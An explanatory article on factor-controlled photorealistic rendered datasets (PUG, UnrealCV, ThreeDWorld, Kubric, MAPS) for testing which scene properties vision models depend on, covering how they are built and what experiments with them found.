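# Photorealistic rendered datasets for testing what vision models are sensitive to

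## What is a factor-controlled rendered test set, and why not use photographs?

A factor-controlled rendered test set is a collection of computer-generated images that researchers use to find out which properties of a scene a vision model depends on. They place an object in a virtual scene, render an image, change one property, such as the background, the object's size or the lighting, and render the scene again. Software generates every image from a list of settings, so the researchers know what differs between any two images.

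PUG: Animals, a dataset from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, contains pictures of the same virtual elephant on a road and in a museum. A researcher can pick one of each in which the elephant's shape, size, skin and angle to the camera all match. Suppose a model labels the elephant correctly on the road but wrongly in the museum. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the change of background must have caused the failure, because nothing about the animal changed. This argument is sound if "background" means the whole environment. The dataset's 64 environments include TokyoDay and TokyoNight, so the light can change along with the scenery.

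### What photographs leave mixed together

Many of the models tested this way are image classifiers. A classifier scores an image against every label on a fixed list, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 labels, 118 of them dog breeds. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is correct. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

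An accuracy figure doesn't show how a model reached it. If the elephants in a set of photographs nearly always stand on dry grass, in daylight, seen from the side, a classifier could do well whether its scores depend on trunks and ears or mostly on dry grass. ImageNet has this problem to some degree. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that it often shows objects on typical backgrounds, in few rotations and from few viewpoints. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, call lighting, pose, background and category "inherently entangled" in natural images. Their example is a pair of older neural networks, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, which score 69.76% and 69.78% on ImageNet but differ markedly in how much the background's colour saturation and the light's power affect them.

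Sorting photographs by setting does not separate the factors either. NICO++ contains about 230,000 photographs sorted by 80 kinds of object and 10 kinds of context, but each photograph still has its own background and its own object. If a model did worse on the dogs in snow than on the dogs on grass, the cause might be the snow, or those particular dogs might be harder to recognise. Bordes and colleagues single out NICO++ for this problem.

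Researchers have also cut photographs apart to measure how much a background reveals about an object's class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that models could classify accurately from backgrounds alone. They then made two sets of composite images, one with each object on a background from its own class and the other with each object on a background from a random class. Because both sets had cut-and-paste artifacts, the difference in accuracy between them measured how much the model depended on the correct background rather than the effect of those artifacts.

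Bersch, Tran and Roig measured the effect more recently in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026). They took the object out of ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with software under human supervision, and kept 1,137 empty scenes. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Part of this may come from the editing, since removing an object can leave traces, as Li, Chen and colleagues note in *ImageNet-E* (2023). But Bersch and colleagues also found an effect of background when they inserted objects into these scenes. Accuracy across 35 models was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones.

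Classifiers still use the object as well as the scene. On a plain black, white or noise background, the same models lost only about 12 to 16 points. Ordinary photographs can't show how much the models rely on each.

### The parts of a rendered scene

A factor is one property of a scene that the experimenter sets, such as background, object size, texture, camera angle, or light. Each factor has a list or range of values. For example, "road" and "museum" are two values of background. A model may look robust or fragile depending on which values the experimenter chooses. A test that turns the camera by ten degrees and one that turns it upside down both vary the camera angle, but a model may pass the first and fail the second.

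The objects and environments are mostly assets, ready-made 3D items that researchers buy or download from online libraries. An object's shape comes from its mesh, a surface made of many small flat faces. A texture covers the mesh and gives it colour and pattern. Because the mesh and texture are separate, an experimenter can give an elephant a grass texture without changing its outline, which would be hard to arrange for a photograph.

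Software then works out the colour of every pixel. Rasterisation does this quickly by projecting the surfaces onto the image and approximating the lighting. Ray tracing follows paths of light as they bounce between surfaces. It is slower, but it reproduces soft shadows, reflections and the bending of light in glass much more faithfully. Greff, Belletti and colleagues (2022) say in *Kubric* that the ray tracer they chose can be several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) slower than a rasteriser.

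A game engine is the software that many video games share, including the code that draws the scene and the tools for designing it. It has to draw fast enough to keep up with a player. Qiu and Yuille (2016), in *UnrealCV*, explain that engines are useful to vision researchers because realistic virtual worlds take a lot of work to build, and the game industry has already done much of it. They add that modifying a single game is slow, and almost impossible if the game is proprietary, but a researcher who modifies the engine can use any world that developers build on it.

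The same pictures can test models trained without ImageNet's labels. A foundation model is trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2, for instance, learned from some 142 million unlabeled images. A vision-language model processes images and text together. CLIP, which is both a foundation model and a vision-language model, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes a caption for each possible answer ("a photo of an elephant") and picks the one CLIP scores as the best match for the image.

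### Control against realism

Bordes and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between realism and control in this kind of testing. A photograph shows an object as it appears in the world, but researchers can't easily change the camera position or the time of day after it is taken. They have tried several compromises.

Simple rendered shapes give the most control. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used them to build *CLEVR*, a test of visual reasoning, because existing benchmarks mixed several sources of error, which made a model's weaknesses hard to locate. CLEVR has 100,000 images, and its objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024). The 96 possible objects are all plain shapes, so CLEVR is poorly suited to testing a classifier that learned from photographs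 of a thousand kinds of thing.

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects at home, with instructions that randomised the object's rotation, the background and the viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping classes, leading models from 2012 to 2018 did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. The team had considered simulation but thought it too easy for modern models. That judgement fits CLEVR better than the later photorealistic sets, on which ImageNet classifiers do badly.

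The drop on ObjectNet is large, but its cause is hard to identify because a photograph taken in somebody's kitchen differs from a typical ImageNet picture in many ways besides the three that the instructions covered. Li and colleagues object that we cannot tell whether the changed attributes or the general difference between the two collections lowered the scores. Galella and colleagues add that ObjectNet offers no way to vary one factor while keeping the others fixed.

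Edited photographs avoid some of this. For ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues started with 4,352 ImageNet photographs, mostly of animals, and edited each one in 11 ways, producing 47,872 images in 373 classes. They separated the subject from its background, then changed the subject's size, position or direction, or made the background simpler or busier, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to blend the parts. Busier backgrounds alone lowered top-1 accuracy by 9.23% on average. The method starts from familiar photographs, so the comparison is closer than with ObjectNet. However, because a photograph is flat, software can rotate the picture of a dog but can't show the dog from behind.

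Photorealistic renders aim to keep CLEVR's control while giving up less realism. Each object is a full 3D model, so the camera can be placed anywhere, and the surfaces and settings look close to those in a photograph. However, some of a vision model's error on these images may occur only because they are not photographs. This part of the error is the rendering gap, and it is the main reason for caution about any result from these datasets.

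Bordes and colleagues decided against text-driven image generators, though these seem easier to use, because a generator may not follow all of its instructions. The experimenter then can't be sure what the image contains. They were judging the generators of 2023, and later ones may follow instructions better. Even so, a renderer has the practical advantage that the settings used to produce an image also serve as its labels.

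### From UnrealCV to MAPS

Researchers were using game engines for such tests by 2016. That year, Qiu and Yuille wrote UnrealCV, a plug-in for Unreal Engine 4 that lets an outside program move the camera, change lights and materials, and read out data such as the distance to each visible surface. They used it to test Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, on one sofa in a virtual living room.

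Qiu and Yuille moved the camera around the sofa at distances between 200 and 290 cm, keeping it pointed at the sofa. They scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more of what is there with fewer false alarms. The score ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. From one side, it fell from 1.000 to 0.100 when the camera was raised from 30 to 60 degrees above the horizontal. People could easily see the sofa in every view. Qiu and Yuille suspected that the photographs in the detector's training set favoured certain viewpoints. One sofa and one detector are too little for a general conclusion, but later work used the same design, keeping the room and furniture fixed and moving only the camera.

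Gan, Schwartz and colleagues followed in 2020 with *ThreeDWorld*, which they present as a general simulator with physics and sound as well as images. Generating test images is only one of its uses. Google Research and partner institutions released Kubric in 2022 as a tool for producing image and video datasets on thousands of machines at once. In 2023, FAIR released the PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) datasets, which were built around controlled factors from the start. MAPS, from a group centred on Goethe University Frankfurt, is the newest and has 2,618 meshes in 560 ImageNet classes, compared with 151 classes in PUG: ImageNet.

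| Suite | Year | Software that draws the images | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnrealCV | 2016 | Unreal Engine 4 | Game engine |
| ThreeDWorld | 2020 | Unity | Game engine |
| Kubric | 2022 | Blender | 3D graphics program |
| PUG | 2023 | Unreal Engine 5 | Game engine |
| MAPS | 2026 | Blender | 3D graphics program |

Kubric and MAPS use Blender, a program for making 3D models and rendering images and films of them, so it is a mistake to call them "game-engine datasets". The confusion probably arises because game developers use Blender widely, as Greff and colleagues mention, but they use it to prepare material for a game, not to run one. Researchers were using Blender for vision tests well before Kubric. *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019) records that CLEVR's shapes were also made with it.

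The choice of renderer affects how the images look. Kubric and MAPS both use Cycles, Blender's ray tracer, whereas Greff and colleagues class UnrealCV and ThreeDWorld as rasterised. Blender images are not always more lifelike, though. MAPS places a single object under a single directional light, and its background varies only in hue and saturation, while PUG: Animals, rendered in Unreal Engine, shows an elephant in a furnished museum.

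## How were the PUG datasets built in Unreal Engine?

Bordes and colleagues built the PUG datasets by turning Unreal Engine 5 into a program that takes scene settings from a Python script and returns an image. Qiu and Yuille's 2016 plug-in, UnrealCV, did something similar with Unreal Engine 4 and is easier to understand.

### How UnrealCV sends commands to a game

An Unreal game normally takes its instructions from a player's keyboard and mouse. Qiu and Yuille wrote UnrealCV, a plug-in that lets another program give the instructions instead. A developer must first compile the game with the plug-in.

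The plug-in acts as a server that starts with the game and waits for commands. The researcher's program, written in Python or MATLAB for example, sends commands through a small library called the client. The client and server exchange plain text over a socket, a standard channel for passing data between programs, so clients are easy to write in other programming languages.

Each command has an action and an address. "vget" reads from the scene, and "vset" changes it. For example, "vset /camera/0/position 0 0 0" moves the first camera to the scene's origin. Then "vget /camera/0/image" saves the camera's view as an image file and returns the file's name. Replacing "image" with "depth" gives the distance from the camera to each visible surface.

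UnrealCV can also produce an object mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to which object. When Qiu and Yuille tested a detector on a virtual sofa, they computed the correct bounding box from the sofa's mask instead of drawing it by hand, then scored the detector against that box.

Qiu and Yuille demonstrated the plug-in in one living room, which Epic Games, the maker of Unreal Engine, had published as a technical demo. They took pictures from random positions at two heights, a person's eye level and a robot vacuum cleaner's, and showed that they could recolour the sofa. The plug-in did not come with a large collection of test images, and they listed the limited variety of 3D content as a remaining problem. The PUG team spent much of its effort on that problem.

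### From bought assets to a finished picture

Bordes and colleagues first selected assets by hand. They bought some from Epic's online marketplace and took others from Sketchfab, a website where artists share and sell 3D models.

They then imported the assets into Unreal's editor and wrote blueprints for them. Blueprints are scripts built by connecting boxes in a diagram instead of typing code. The PUG blueprints define a generic scene with adjustable settings, so the same program can show an elephant in a museum or a penguin on a racetrack. The team compiled this scene into a Linux program that runs on an ordinary GPU cluster.

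To get a picture, a researcher writes the settings in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The settings might specify an elephant, a museum, a scale of 1.3, a camera angle of 45 degrees and a grass texture. TorchMultiverse, a Python library the team wrote for this purpose, sends them to the running Unreal program, which changes the scene to match. The researcher then sends a command to freeze the scene, presumably so that nothing moves during the capture, and receives the image.

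The messages travel over WebRTC, a technology that web browsers use for live video and data. Epic Games also uses WebRTC, which keeps the delay between a user and a distant Unreal application as low as possible, according to its *Overview of Pixel Streaming in Unreal Engine*. In PUG, WebRTC serves the same purpose as the socket in the earlier UnrealCV, which Bordes and colleagues acknowledge as a similar interface.

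The PUG researchers worked directly in Unreal Engine rather than trying to provide a general simulator like ThreeDWorld. They thought the engine was simple enough for other researchers to use directly, and working without an intermediate platform let them use most of the game content on Epic's marketplace.

### What the rendering cost

The team reports that rendering a 512 by 512 pixel image takes about one second on a V100, an Nvidia GPU. At that speed, one GPU would need about two and a half days to render the 215,040 images of PUG: Animals. The team used 64 GPUs, so each had 3,360 images to render, which would take about 56 minutes. This is consistent with the reported time of "around 1h". PUG: ImageNet, with 88,328 images, would take about 23 minutes on the same hardware.

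Preparing the scenes probably took much longer than rendering them. According to the PUG datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, the data was collected between June 2022 and June 2023, and only the authors worked on it. Once a scene exists, though, rendering another hundred thousand images takes less than an hour of cluster time.

One second per image is slow for a game engine. Bordes and colleagues consider their system too slow for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often over millions of simulated attempts. Speed matters less for a fixed test set because each image is rendered only once. The connection would also let a training program request new images while it runs, but the team left that and video for later work.

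### The record of every setting

Each dataset comes with a CSV file, a plain-text table that lists the settings for every image. For PUG: Animals, the columns are file name, environment, animal, size, camera angle and texture. Hugging Face's *PUG Animals* page shows the first rows, starting with an ammonite (an extinct shelled sea creature) in the "Egypt" environment at scale 0.7, camera angle 0 and with its default texture. In the next three rows, only the texture changes, to sky, grass and asphalt. After 48 rows, the same ammonite appears in the desert.

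This table makes matched comparisons easy. A researcher can find matching pictures of the elephant on the road and in the museum by pairing rows with the same size, angle and texture.

Users can only separate properties that have their own column in the table, and PUG: Animals has no column for lighting. The datasets also lack object masks, which UnrealCV could produce in 2016. Bordes and colleagues list detailed masks among the improvements they would like to make.

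### What the four datasets contain

The team used the pipeline to make four datasets, including PUG: SPAR (Scene, Position, Attribute and Relation) and PUG: AR4T (Attributes and Relations for Training).

| Dataset | Images | Objects and settings | What varies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUG: Animals | 215,040 | 70 animals, 64 environments | Environment, size, texture, camera angle | Testing models on conditions absent from their training; studying how models represent images |
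| PUG: ImageNet | 88,328 | 724 assets in 151 classes, 64 environments | Environment, size, texture, camera angle, object angle, light | Testing classifiers trained on ImageNet |
| PUG: SPAR | 43,560 | 32 animals, 10 environments | Environment, number of animals, position, texture | Testing vision-language models |
| PUG: AR4T | 249,986 for training, 23,216 for testing | 680 assets, 28 backgrounds | Spatial relation, material, colour, size, pattern | Further training of vision-language models |

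The animals in PUG: Animals, which range from cats and horses to tarantulas and dinosaurs, all come from one bundle on Epic's marketplace. Each appears at three sizes (0.7, 1 and 1.3 times the default), with four textures and from four camera angles, for a total of 48 images per animal in each environment. The dataset contains every combination, so the white shark appears as often in the library as on the ocean floor. This is useful for experiments because a model can't use the background to identify the animal, but many of the scenes would never occur in a photograph.

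PUG: ImageNet uses Sketchfab assets of objects that ImageNet classifiers already have labels for, with about five assets per class on average. The classes are mostly everyday things such as toasters, umbrellas and pizzas. The camera and the object can each turn in yaw (left or right), pitch (up or down) and roll (tilting sideways), with six values for each, giving 18 camera angles and 18 object angles.

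The published descriptions are inconsistent about some of the other factors. *PUG* gives the number of sizes as seven but lists only six, from 0.5 to 1.6, and it gives nine textures in one place and ten in another. The total number of images shows that six sizes and nine textures must be right. PUG: ImageNet changes one factor at a time, so each asset should have 64 images for environments, 18 for camera angles, 18 for object angles, 6 for sizes, 9 for textures and 7 for lights, or 122 in all. Multiplied by 724 assets, this gives exactly the dataset's 88,328 images. One more size or texture would have produced 89,052.

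The paper also describes the lighting factor as seven light intensities, but the values it lists are colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. A model that fails on these images has trouble with strongly coloured light, which is rare in photographs, rather than with dim light.

PUG: SPAR reuses 32 of the animals and places one or two of them in a scene, side by side or one above the other. In some images, the animals have a pair of textures, either blue and red or grass and stone. The dataset includes every combination except that, according to the datasheet, the blue or grass animal always stands on the left. If a model identifies the blue animal more reliably than the red one, these images alone can't show whether colour or position made the difference.

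The datasheet reserves PUG: ImageNet and PUG: SPAR for testing, but researchers may divide PUG: Animals into training and test images as they choose. The team made PUG: AR4T for further training of vision-language models, and it pairs each image with a caption. One part covers 13 spatial relations, such as "behind" and "to the left of", and the other covers 53 variants of materials, colours, sizes and patterns. For scenes with two objects, the team also rendered a version with the objects' positions or attributes swapped.

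Sketchfab artists work at very different scales, so the team first rescaled each AR4T asset to a common size and then varied the size at random. They placed the objects at fixed coordinates for each relation, with a small random shift so that a model couldn't learn the relation from exact positions. The coordinates for "on", "on top of" and "above" are identical, with one object 300 units over the other. The longest edge of an object is at most 200. If both numbers use the same unit, a banana "on" a chair floats above it, and a model can't learn the difference between "on" and "above" from these images.

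The paper's total of 249,986 training images for AR4T also seems wrong, probably because two digits were swapped. The two parts have 101,920 and 147,976 images, which add up to 249,896. The difference of 90 images has no practical importance.

### Uneven assets and hidden objects

According to the datasheet, PUG: Animals and PUG: SPAR are "very clean" and each animal is easy to identify, but the quality of the Sketchfab assets in PUG: ImageNet and PUG: AR4T varies significantly, even though the team picked them by hand. A single bundle of animals is likely to be more uniform than hundreds of models from a public website.

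Differences in asset quality matter most for comparisons between classes. If a classifier recognises the soccer balls but not the locomotives, the locomotives may be worse 3D models. Comparisons within one asset are safer. If a classifier recognises a particular toaster in one environment but not in another, the toaster's quality was the same in both, although a change of environment may more easily disrupt recognition of a crude toaster.

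According to the datasheet, the team also did not filter out images in which something blocks the view of the object. If a column in the museum hides half of the elephant, a model may fail because of the hidden half, but the failure would look like an effect of the unusual setting. The CSV file doesn't record how much of the object is visible. Object masks would let a researcher find such images automatically by counting the object's pixels. Without masks, someone has to look at the images or use other software to find the object's outline.

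### Licence and access

The four datasets have a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC, which lets others copy and adapt the images for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The team added a ban on using the images to train generative AI models. Epic's terms also apply to content from its marketplace.

Bordes and colleagues did not contact the artists individually. If an artist asks them to remove an asset, they promise to publish a new version of the dataset without it and stop hosting the old one. Two papers reporting results on PUG: ImageNet could therefore have used different images, so it is sensible to record the version.

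In April 2024, the GitHub page for *PUG* had download links for all four datasets, totaling about 218 gigabytes. The largest, PUG: AR4T, takes up 97 gigabytes, and the smallest, PUG: SPAR, takes up 16. The page also offered code for loading the images and for requesting new ones from a running Unreal environment. The last recorded change to the code was on 4 April 2024. Hugging Face has also hosted copies of PUG: Animals, PUG: ImageNet and PUG: SPAR, the last under the name PUG_SPAR. It is unconfirmed whether all these links still work in late 2026.

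The images are easier to reuse than the scenes. The GitHub page lists the assets and explains how to build an environment, but it does not list the compiled Unreal programs. The finished images are enough for a study that uses only the published values, but a researcher who wants to add a new camera angle may have to obtain the assets and rebuild the scene.

### What newer Unreal tools add

More recent tools produce moving scenes and let a program act in them. UnrealZoo, which builds on UnrealCV, is for researchers who train agents, programs that choose their own actions. The library in UnrealZoo's *Gym Interface* connects Unreal Engine 4 and 5 to Gym, OpenAI's Python interface for reinforcement learning. In one ready-made task, the agent tracks a target through a suburb in daylight and receives object masks as its view. The agent's movements determine the next camera view, whereas in PUG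 the experimenter fixes every view in advance.

*Isekai3D SDG* (Karp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that makes training data from simulated gameplay. It has more than 500 human characters and more than 245 environments, from homes and city streets to a science-fiction laboratory. The system first simulates a character moving through an environment and records the movements, actions and camera path without rendering anything. It then replays the recording and renders it.

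Researchers can replay the same recording from the character's own viewpoint or from above, at another resolution, or with depth and a label for each object instead of ordinary colour. A video model could thus see the same walk down the same street from two camera positions. PUG offers this kind of match only for still images. Researchers can't change the environment in a replay, because they choose it before the recording begins. To compare a street with a forest, they would have to run a new simulation, and the character might then move differently.

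Karp and colleagues also try to make scenes easier to rebuild. Their full Unreal project takes up about a terabyte of disk space, so they package the system as a game that runs without the Unreal editor, and researchers download only the environments they need. They present it mainly as a source of training data but mention that the variety of environments could also support robustness tests. Their report includes no such test and gives no public download address. PUG's still images remain the more direct tool for controlled tests of image classifiers, because they cover many kinds of object and already have ImageNet labels.

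## How do ThreeDWorld and Kubric work, and what have they tested?

ThreeDWorld and Kubric, like PUG, let a researcher describe a scene in Python and get back images with exact labels. But their developers had broader aims than PUG's, and only some of their experiments are relevant to what a vision model is sensitive to.

### How a controller builds a scene in ThreeDWorld

ThreeDWorld has two main parts, which Gan and colleagues call the build and the controller. The build is a compiled Unity program that draws images, simulates physics and produces sound. The controller is a Python script that the researcher writes. Schwartz and Alter (2022) explain in *ThreeDWorld (TDW) Tutorial* that the two communicate over TCP/IP, the standard internet protocols. The build can therefore run on the researcher's laptop or on a remote server.

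The controller sends a list of commands to the build, which carries them out, moves the physics forward by one step and returns the data the controller requested. There are more than 200 commands, and one list can hold any number of them, so a researcher can swap an object, turn the camera and change the light before the next image.

In a short example from Gan and colleagues, the controller loads a scene, creates an empty room and adds a marble table. It then requests the coordinates of the table's outer edges (its bounds) and uses the height of the tabletop to place a box on it. Finally, it adds a camera, points it at the box and requests an image. Measuring the table first avoids the problem in PUG: AR4T, where fixed coordinates seem to leave a banana floating above a chair.

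The objects are stored on an Amazon server. The build downloads each one when a controller requests it and keeps a copy, so later scenes with the same objects load almost instantly.

### Objects, materials and light

The object library had about 2,500 models in 200 categories when Gan and colleagues described it, and over 2,800 models by April 2022. The models include furniture, appliances, animals, vehicles and toys. Their categories come from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning that also supplied ImageNet's labels. The developers scaled every model to its real-world size and gave it a standard orientation. The standard orientation helps with tests of rotation, because a 30-degree turn starts from the same orientation for every chair.

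ThreeDWorld also has more than 500 materials, many scanned from real surfaces. Each material specifies how a surface reflects light, so the same steel looks different in sunshine and in shade. A controller can change an object's material without changing its mass or friction. Gan and colleagues mention objects that look like concrete but bounce like rubber, which would help test whether a model predicts motion from appearance alone.

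ThreeDWorld lights a scene mainly from two sources. One is a single light that acts as the sun and casts the shadows. The other is a skybox, a panoramic photograph that surrounds the scene. These photographs record a much wider range of brightness than ordinary ones, so the software can use them to light the objects. ThreeDWorld has over 100 skyboxes, half indoor and half outdoor, taken at different times of day. Most indoor scenes also have lamps.

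When a researcher picks a skybox, ThreeDWorld automatically adjusts the sun's height, brightness and direction to match the shadows in the photograph. This makes the image more believable, but it also means that changing the skybox changes the colour of the light and the length, strength and direction of the shadows all at once. If a classifier recognised a chair under one skybox and missed it under another, the researcher wouldn't know which of these changes mattered. Rotating a single skybox changes fewer things, although the reflections and the view behind the object still change along with the shadows.

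### Training a network on ThreeDWorld images

Gan and colleagues tested whether a network could learn useful visual features from ThreeDWorld images instead of photographs. They generated 1.3 million images, about as many as ImageNet has. Each showed one of 2,000 objects at a random place in an environment, with random weather and time of day.

Random placement often gives bad images, such as one where a wall hides the chair, so the controller first tested each position at only 32 by 32 pixels before rendering the final image. It rendered the object once with nothing in the way and once with the scenery in place, compared the two, and rejected positions that failed a set threshold. PUG did not filter its images this way.

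The team then trained four copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, each on a different dataset: ImageNet, the ThreeDWorld images, SceneNet, and AI2-THOR. The last two both provide computer-generated indoor scenes. Afterwards, it trained each network further on seven collections of photographs that require fine distinctions, for example between types of aircraft or breeds of dog.

The network pretrained on ImageNet reached an average accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for ThreeDWorld, 0.63 for AI2-THOR and 0.40 for SceneNet. ThreeDWorld and ImageNet tied at 0.86 on cars. They differed most on dogs, where ThreeDWorld reached 0.67 and ImageNet 0.72. ImageNet's 118 dog breeds probably gave it an advantage.

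This is good evidence that a network can learn from ThreeDWorld images, but we learn little from it about what the network is sensitive to. The further training used photographs, and the test did not vary background, size or light in a controlled way. The comparison also lacks a network trained only on the photographs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.76 came from them alone.

We also can't attribute the result to realistic rendering, because the ThreeDWorld images differed from the AI2-THOR images in their objects and settings as well as in how they looked. Gan and colleagues wrote that they were still exploring the relative importance of object variety, background variety and image quality.

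### Where people and networks look

Another experiment compared human attention with a neural network's. People in virtual reality headsets watched several robots, some of which moved like living things and some like inanimate objects. Their only instruction was to look at whatever they wanted. ThreeDWorld moved a virtual camera to match their head movements, and the team used the object masks to work out which robots were in view.

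The network also controlled where it looked. Its objective was to improve its predictions of what the robots would do, so it turned towards the robots for which it expected the most improvement. Gan and colleagues report that its overall pattern of attention was "quite similar" to that of the adults, although it had no built-in preference for living things.

The robots had no distinguishing surface features, so people and the network could tell them apart only by their movement. The design is well controlled, but it tests sensitivity to motion rather than to an object's appearance in a still image. Head direction is also only a rough measure of gaze, since people can move their eyes without turning their heads.

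### What physics and sound add

ThreeDWorld uses PhysX, Unity's usual physics engine, for rigid objects. For cloth, liquids and soft objects it originally used Nvidia Flex, which represents everything as particles. When objects collide, ThreeDWorld computes the sound from their materials, masses and speeds.

Gan and colleagues used ThreeDWorld to compare what a network can learn from seeing and from hearing. They made videos of objects dropping onto tables and benches, then trained classifiers to classify each object by material and mass. The test videos had different objects, tables and motions from the training videos.

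| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy on material | Accuracy on mass |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Sound only | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Video and sound | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Predictions from vision were especially poor for mass. This may be partly because the team averaged each frame's features from an ImageNet-trained network over 25 frames, which discards the order of events. A model that tracked the bounce might have done better. The sounds were simulated too, so the high scores for hearing could partly reflect regularities in the simulator. In a separate test on 300 recordings of real objects, a network trained on ThreeDWorld's sounds identified the material with 0.66 accuracy, compared with 0.34 for one trained on an older synthetic set.

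Ruiz and colleagues used ThreeDWorld for a test closer to PUG's, comparing how convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs of vision network, respond to changes in a scene. The SyViC dataset pairs ThreeDWorld images with captions for training vision-language models. Schwartz and Alter also show chair images made for recording the neural responses of primates. The camera and the object's position varied at random in these images, and in some the sun's angle or the object's material did too.

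### A Kubric script from start to finish

Kubric is a Python library that connects Blender to PyBullet, a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. A researcher writes a script, called a worker, that creates and renders one random scene, then runs it thousands of times to make a dataset.

Greff and colleagues give a complete worker script of about 30 lines. It first creates an empty scene of 640 by 640 pixels and links it to Blender and PyBullet. Kubric then passes every change in the scene to both programs, so the researcher doesn't have to describe each object twice.

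The script next places a camera above and to one side of the centre, pointing at it. It adds a wide, flat block as the floor and a lamp above it. It then creates a random number generator with the seed 42, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence of "random" choices. Anyone who runs the script with the same seed gets the same scene.

A loop adds eight objects. For each one, the generator picks a shape, a colour and a starting velocity, and sets whether the object is metallic and whether it is transparent. Kubric tries random positions for the object until it doesn't overlap with anything else.

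PyBullet then simulates the motion, and Kubric converts the resulting paths into instructions for Blender. Cycles, Blender's ray tracer, renders the frames. Alongside the colour images, Kubric saves masks of the objects, the depth at each pixel, the direction each surface faces, and the optical flow, which records how each point moves across the image between frames. A JSON file records the camera settings and details of every object. The script also saves the scene as a Blender file, so a researcher can check it for mistakes before spending hours on rendering.

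The seed makes matched comparisons possible, but a careless change to the script can spoil them. If a researcher wants the same eight objects without any metal and replaces the random choice of metal with a fixed value, the generator makes one fewer random choice per object. Its later choices then shift, so the colours and shapes change too. The researcher can avoid this by making all the random choices first and changing the metal afterwards. Changing an object's size can also alter the layout, because objects of a different size collide differently and may end up elsewhere.

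### Kubric's assets

Kubric comes with several collections of ready-made assets. The largest is ShapeNetCore, with 51,300 3D models in 55 categories. ShapeNet's models did not render well in Blender, so Kubric's developers wrote software to repair their surfaces. Converting the collection took about 16 hours on an 80-core machine, and a few models could not be converted.

Google Scanned Objects is smaller but more realistic, with 3D scans of about 1,000 real household objects. Kubric gets surface textures and panoramic photographs from Polyhaven, a public library. It uses the photographs for both background and lighting, much as ThreeDWorld uses its skyboxes. Kubric also has a set of eleven basic shapes for simple trials.

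Kubric has far more object models than the 724 in PUG: ImageNet, but its ShapeNetCore models cover only 55 categories, while PUG: ImageNet covers 151 ImageNet classes. A researcher testing an ImageNet classifier would also have to match ShapeNet's categories to ImageNet's labels.

### What Kubric's controlled datasets found

Greff and colleagues made 13 datasets to demonstrate Kubric. Most provide training data or a general benchmark, but a few let researchers measure the effect of changing one property. Several of these concern neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF is a network that learns a single scene from pictures taken at known camera positions, then produces pictures of it from new positions. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which is higher when the produced picture is closer to the correct one.

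One dataset covers flat surfaces with computer-generated noise textures, from broad blotches to tiny specks. A NeRF trained on it reproduced finer textures less accurately, with PSNR falling from 28.1 for the coarsest to 23.4 for the finest. But it located the surface more precisely as the textures became finer, with the variance of its depth estimates falling from 0.026 to 0.022.

Fine texture probably improves the shape slightly because each speck has to line up from every camera position, which limits where the network can place the surface. A plain surface can look right even if the network represents it as a thick fog. A researcher who measured only image quality would miss this improvement and conclude that fine texture is simply harder.

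In another dataset, the team broke a basic assumption of NeRFs, that nothing in the scene moves, by adding a monkey's head to the training pictures. In one version the head appeared at random places, and in another it shifted around a fixed spot. Using test pictures without the head, they compared a standard NeRF, which minimizes squared errors, with one that minimizes absolute errors and is therefore less affected by a few very large errors.

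| Training pictures | PSNR with squared errors | PSNR with absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| No head | 43.5 dB | 42.8 dB |
| Head at random places | 25.5 dB | 40.4 dB |
| Head shifting around one spot | 27.4 dB | 37.1 dB |

Greff and colleagues conclude that the head is harder to ignore when it stays around one spot. Their results support this only for the version of the model that uses absolute errors. In the version that uses squared errors, the head did more harm when it appeared at random places. Which of two changes to a scene is harder can therefore depend on the version of the model.

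The team also tested shiny surfaces, whose reflections shift as the camera moves. They rendered ShapeNet objects with a glossy material and used two networks to produce new views from a few given ones. Both networks did worse on the glossy objects than on matte ones. PixelNeRF's PSNR was 29.96 compared with 32.11, and that of Light Field Networks was 26.77 compared with 29.71. The glossy objects had random colours and three randomly placed lights, but Greff and colleagues do not say whether the matte ones did too, so some of the difference may come from the colours or the lighting.

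Five video datasets, MOVi-A to MOVi-E, test whether a model can divide a video into separate objects. The videos get harder from A to E, but most steps change more than one thing. MOVi-C, for instance, introduces both real-world backgrounds and scanned objects. The main change from D to E is that the camera moves, so a difference in a model's results between those two is easier to explain.

With that change, the SAVi model's score fell from 19.4% to 2.7%, where 100% would be a perfect division. Another model, SIMONe, scored 34.1% before and 34.9% after. SAVi's score may have fallen because the model learns from optical flow, and a moving camera makes even stationary objects move across the image. The size of the fall is uncertain, though. SAVi's score on MOVi-D has a reported spread of plus or minus 8 points, and when SAVi was given the objects' positions in the first frame, its score fell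 only from 9.9% to 7.5%.

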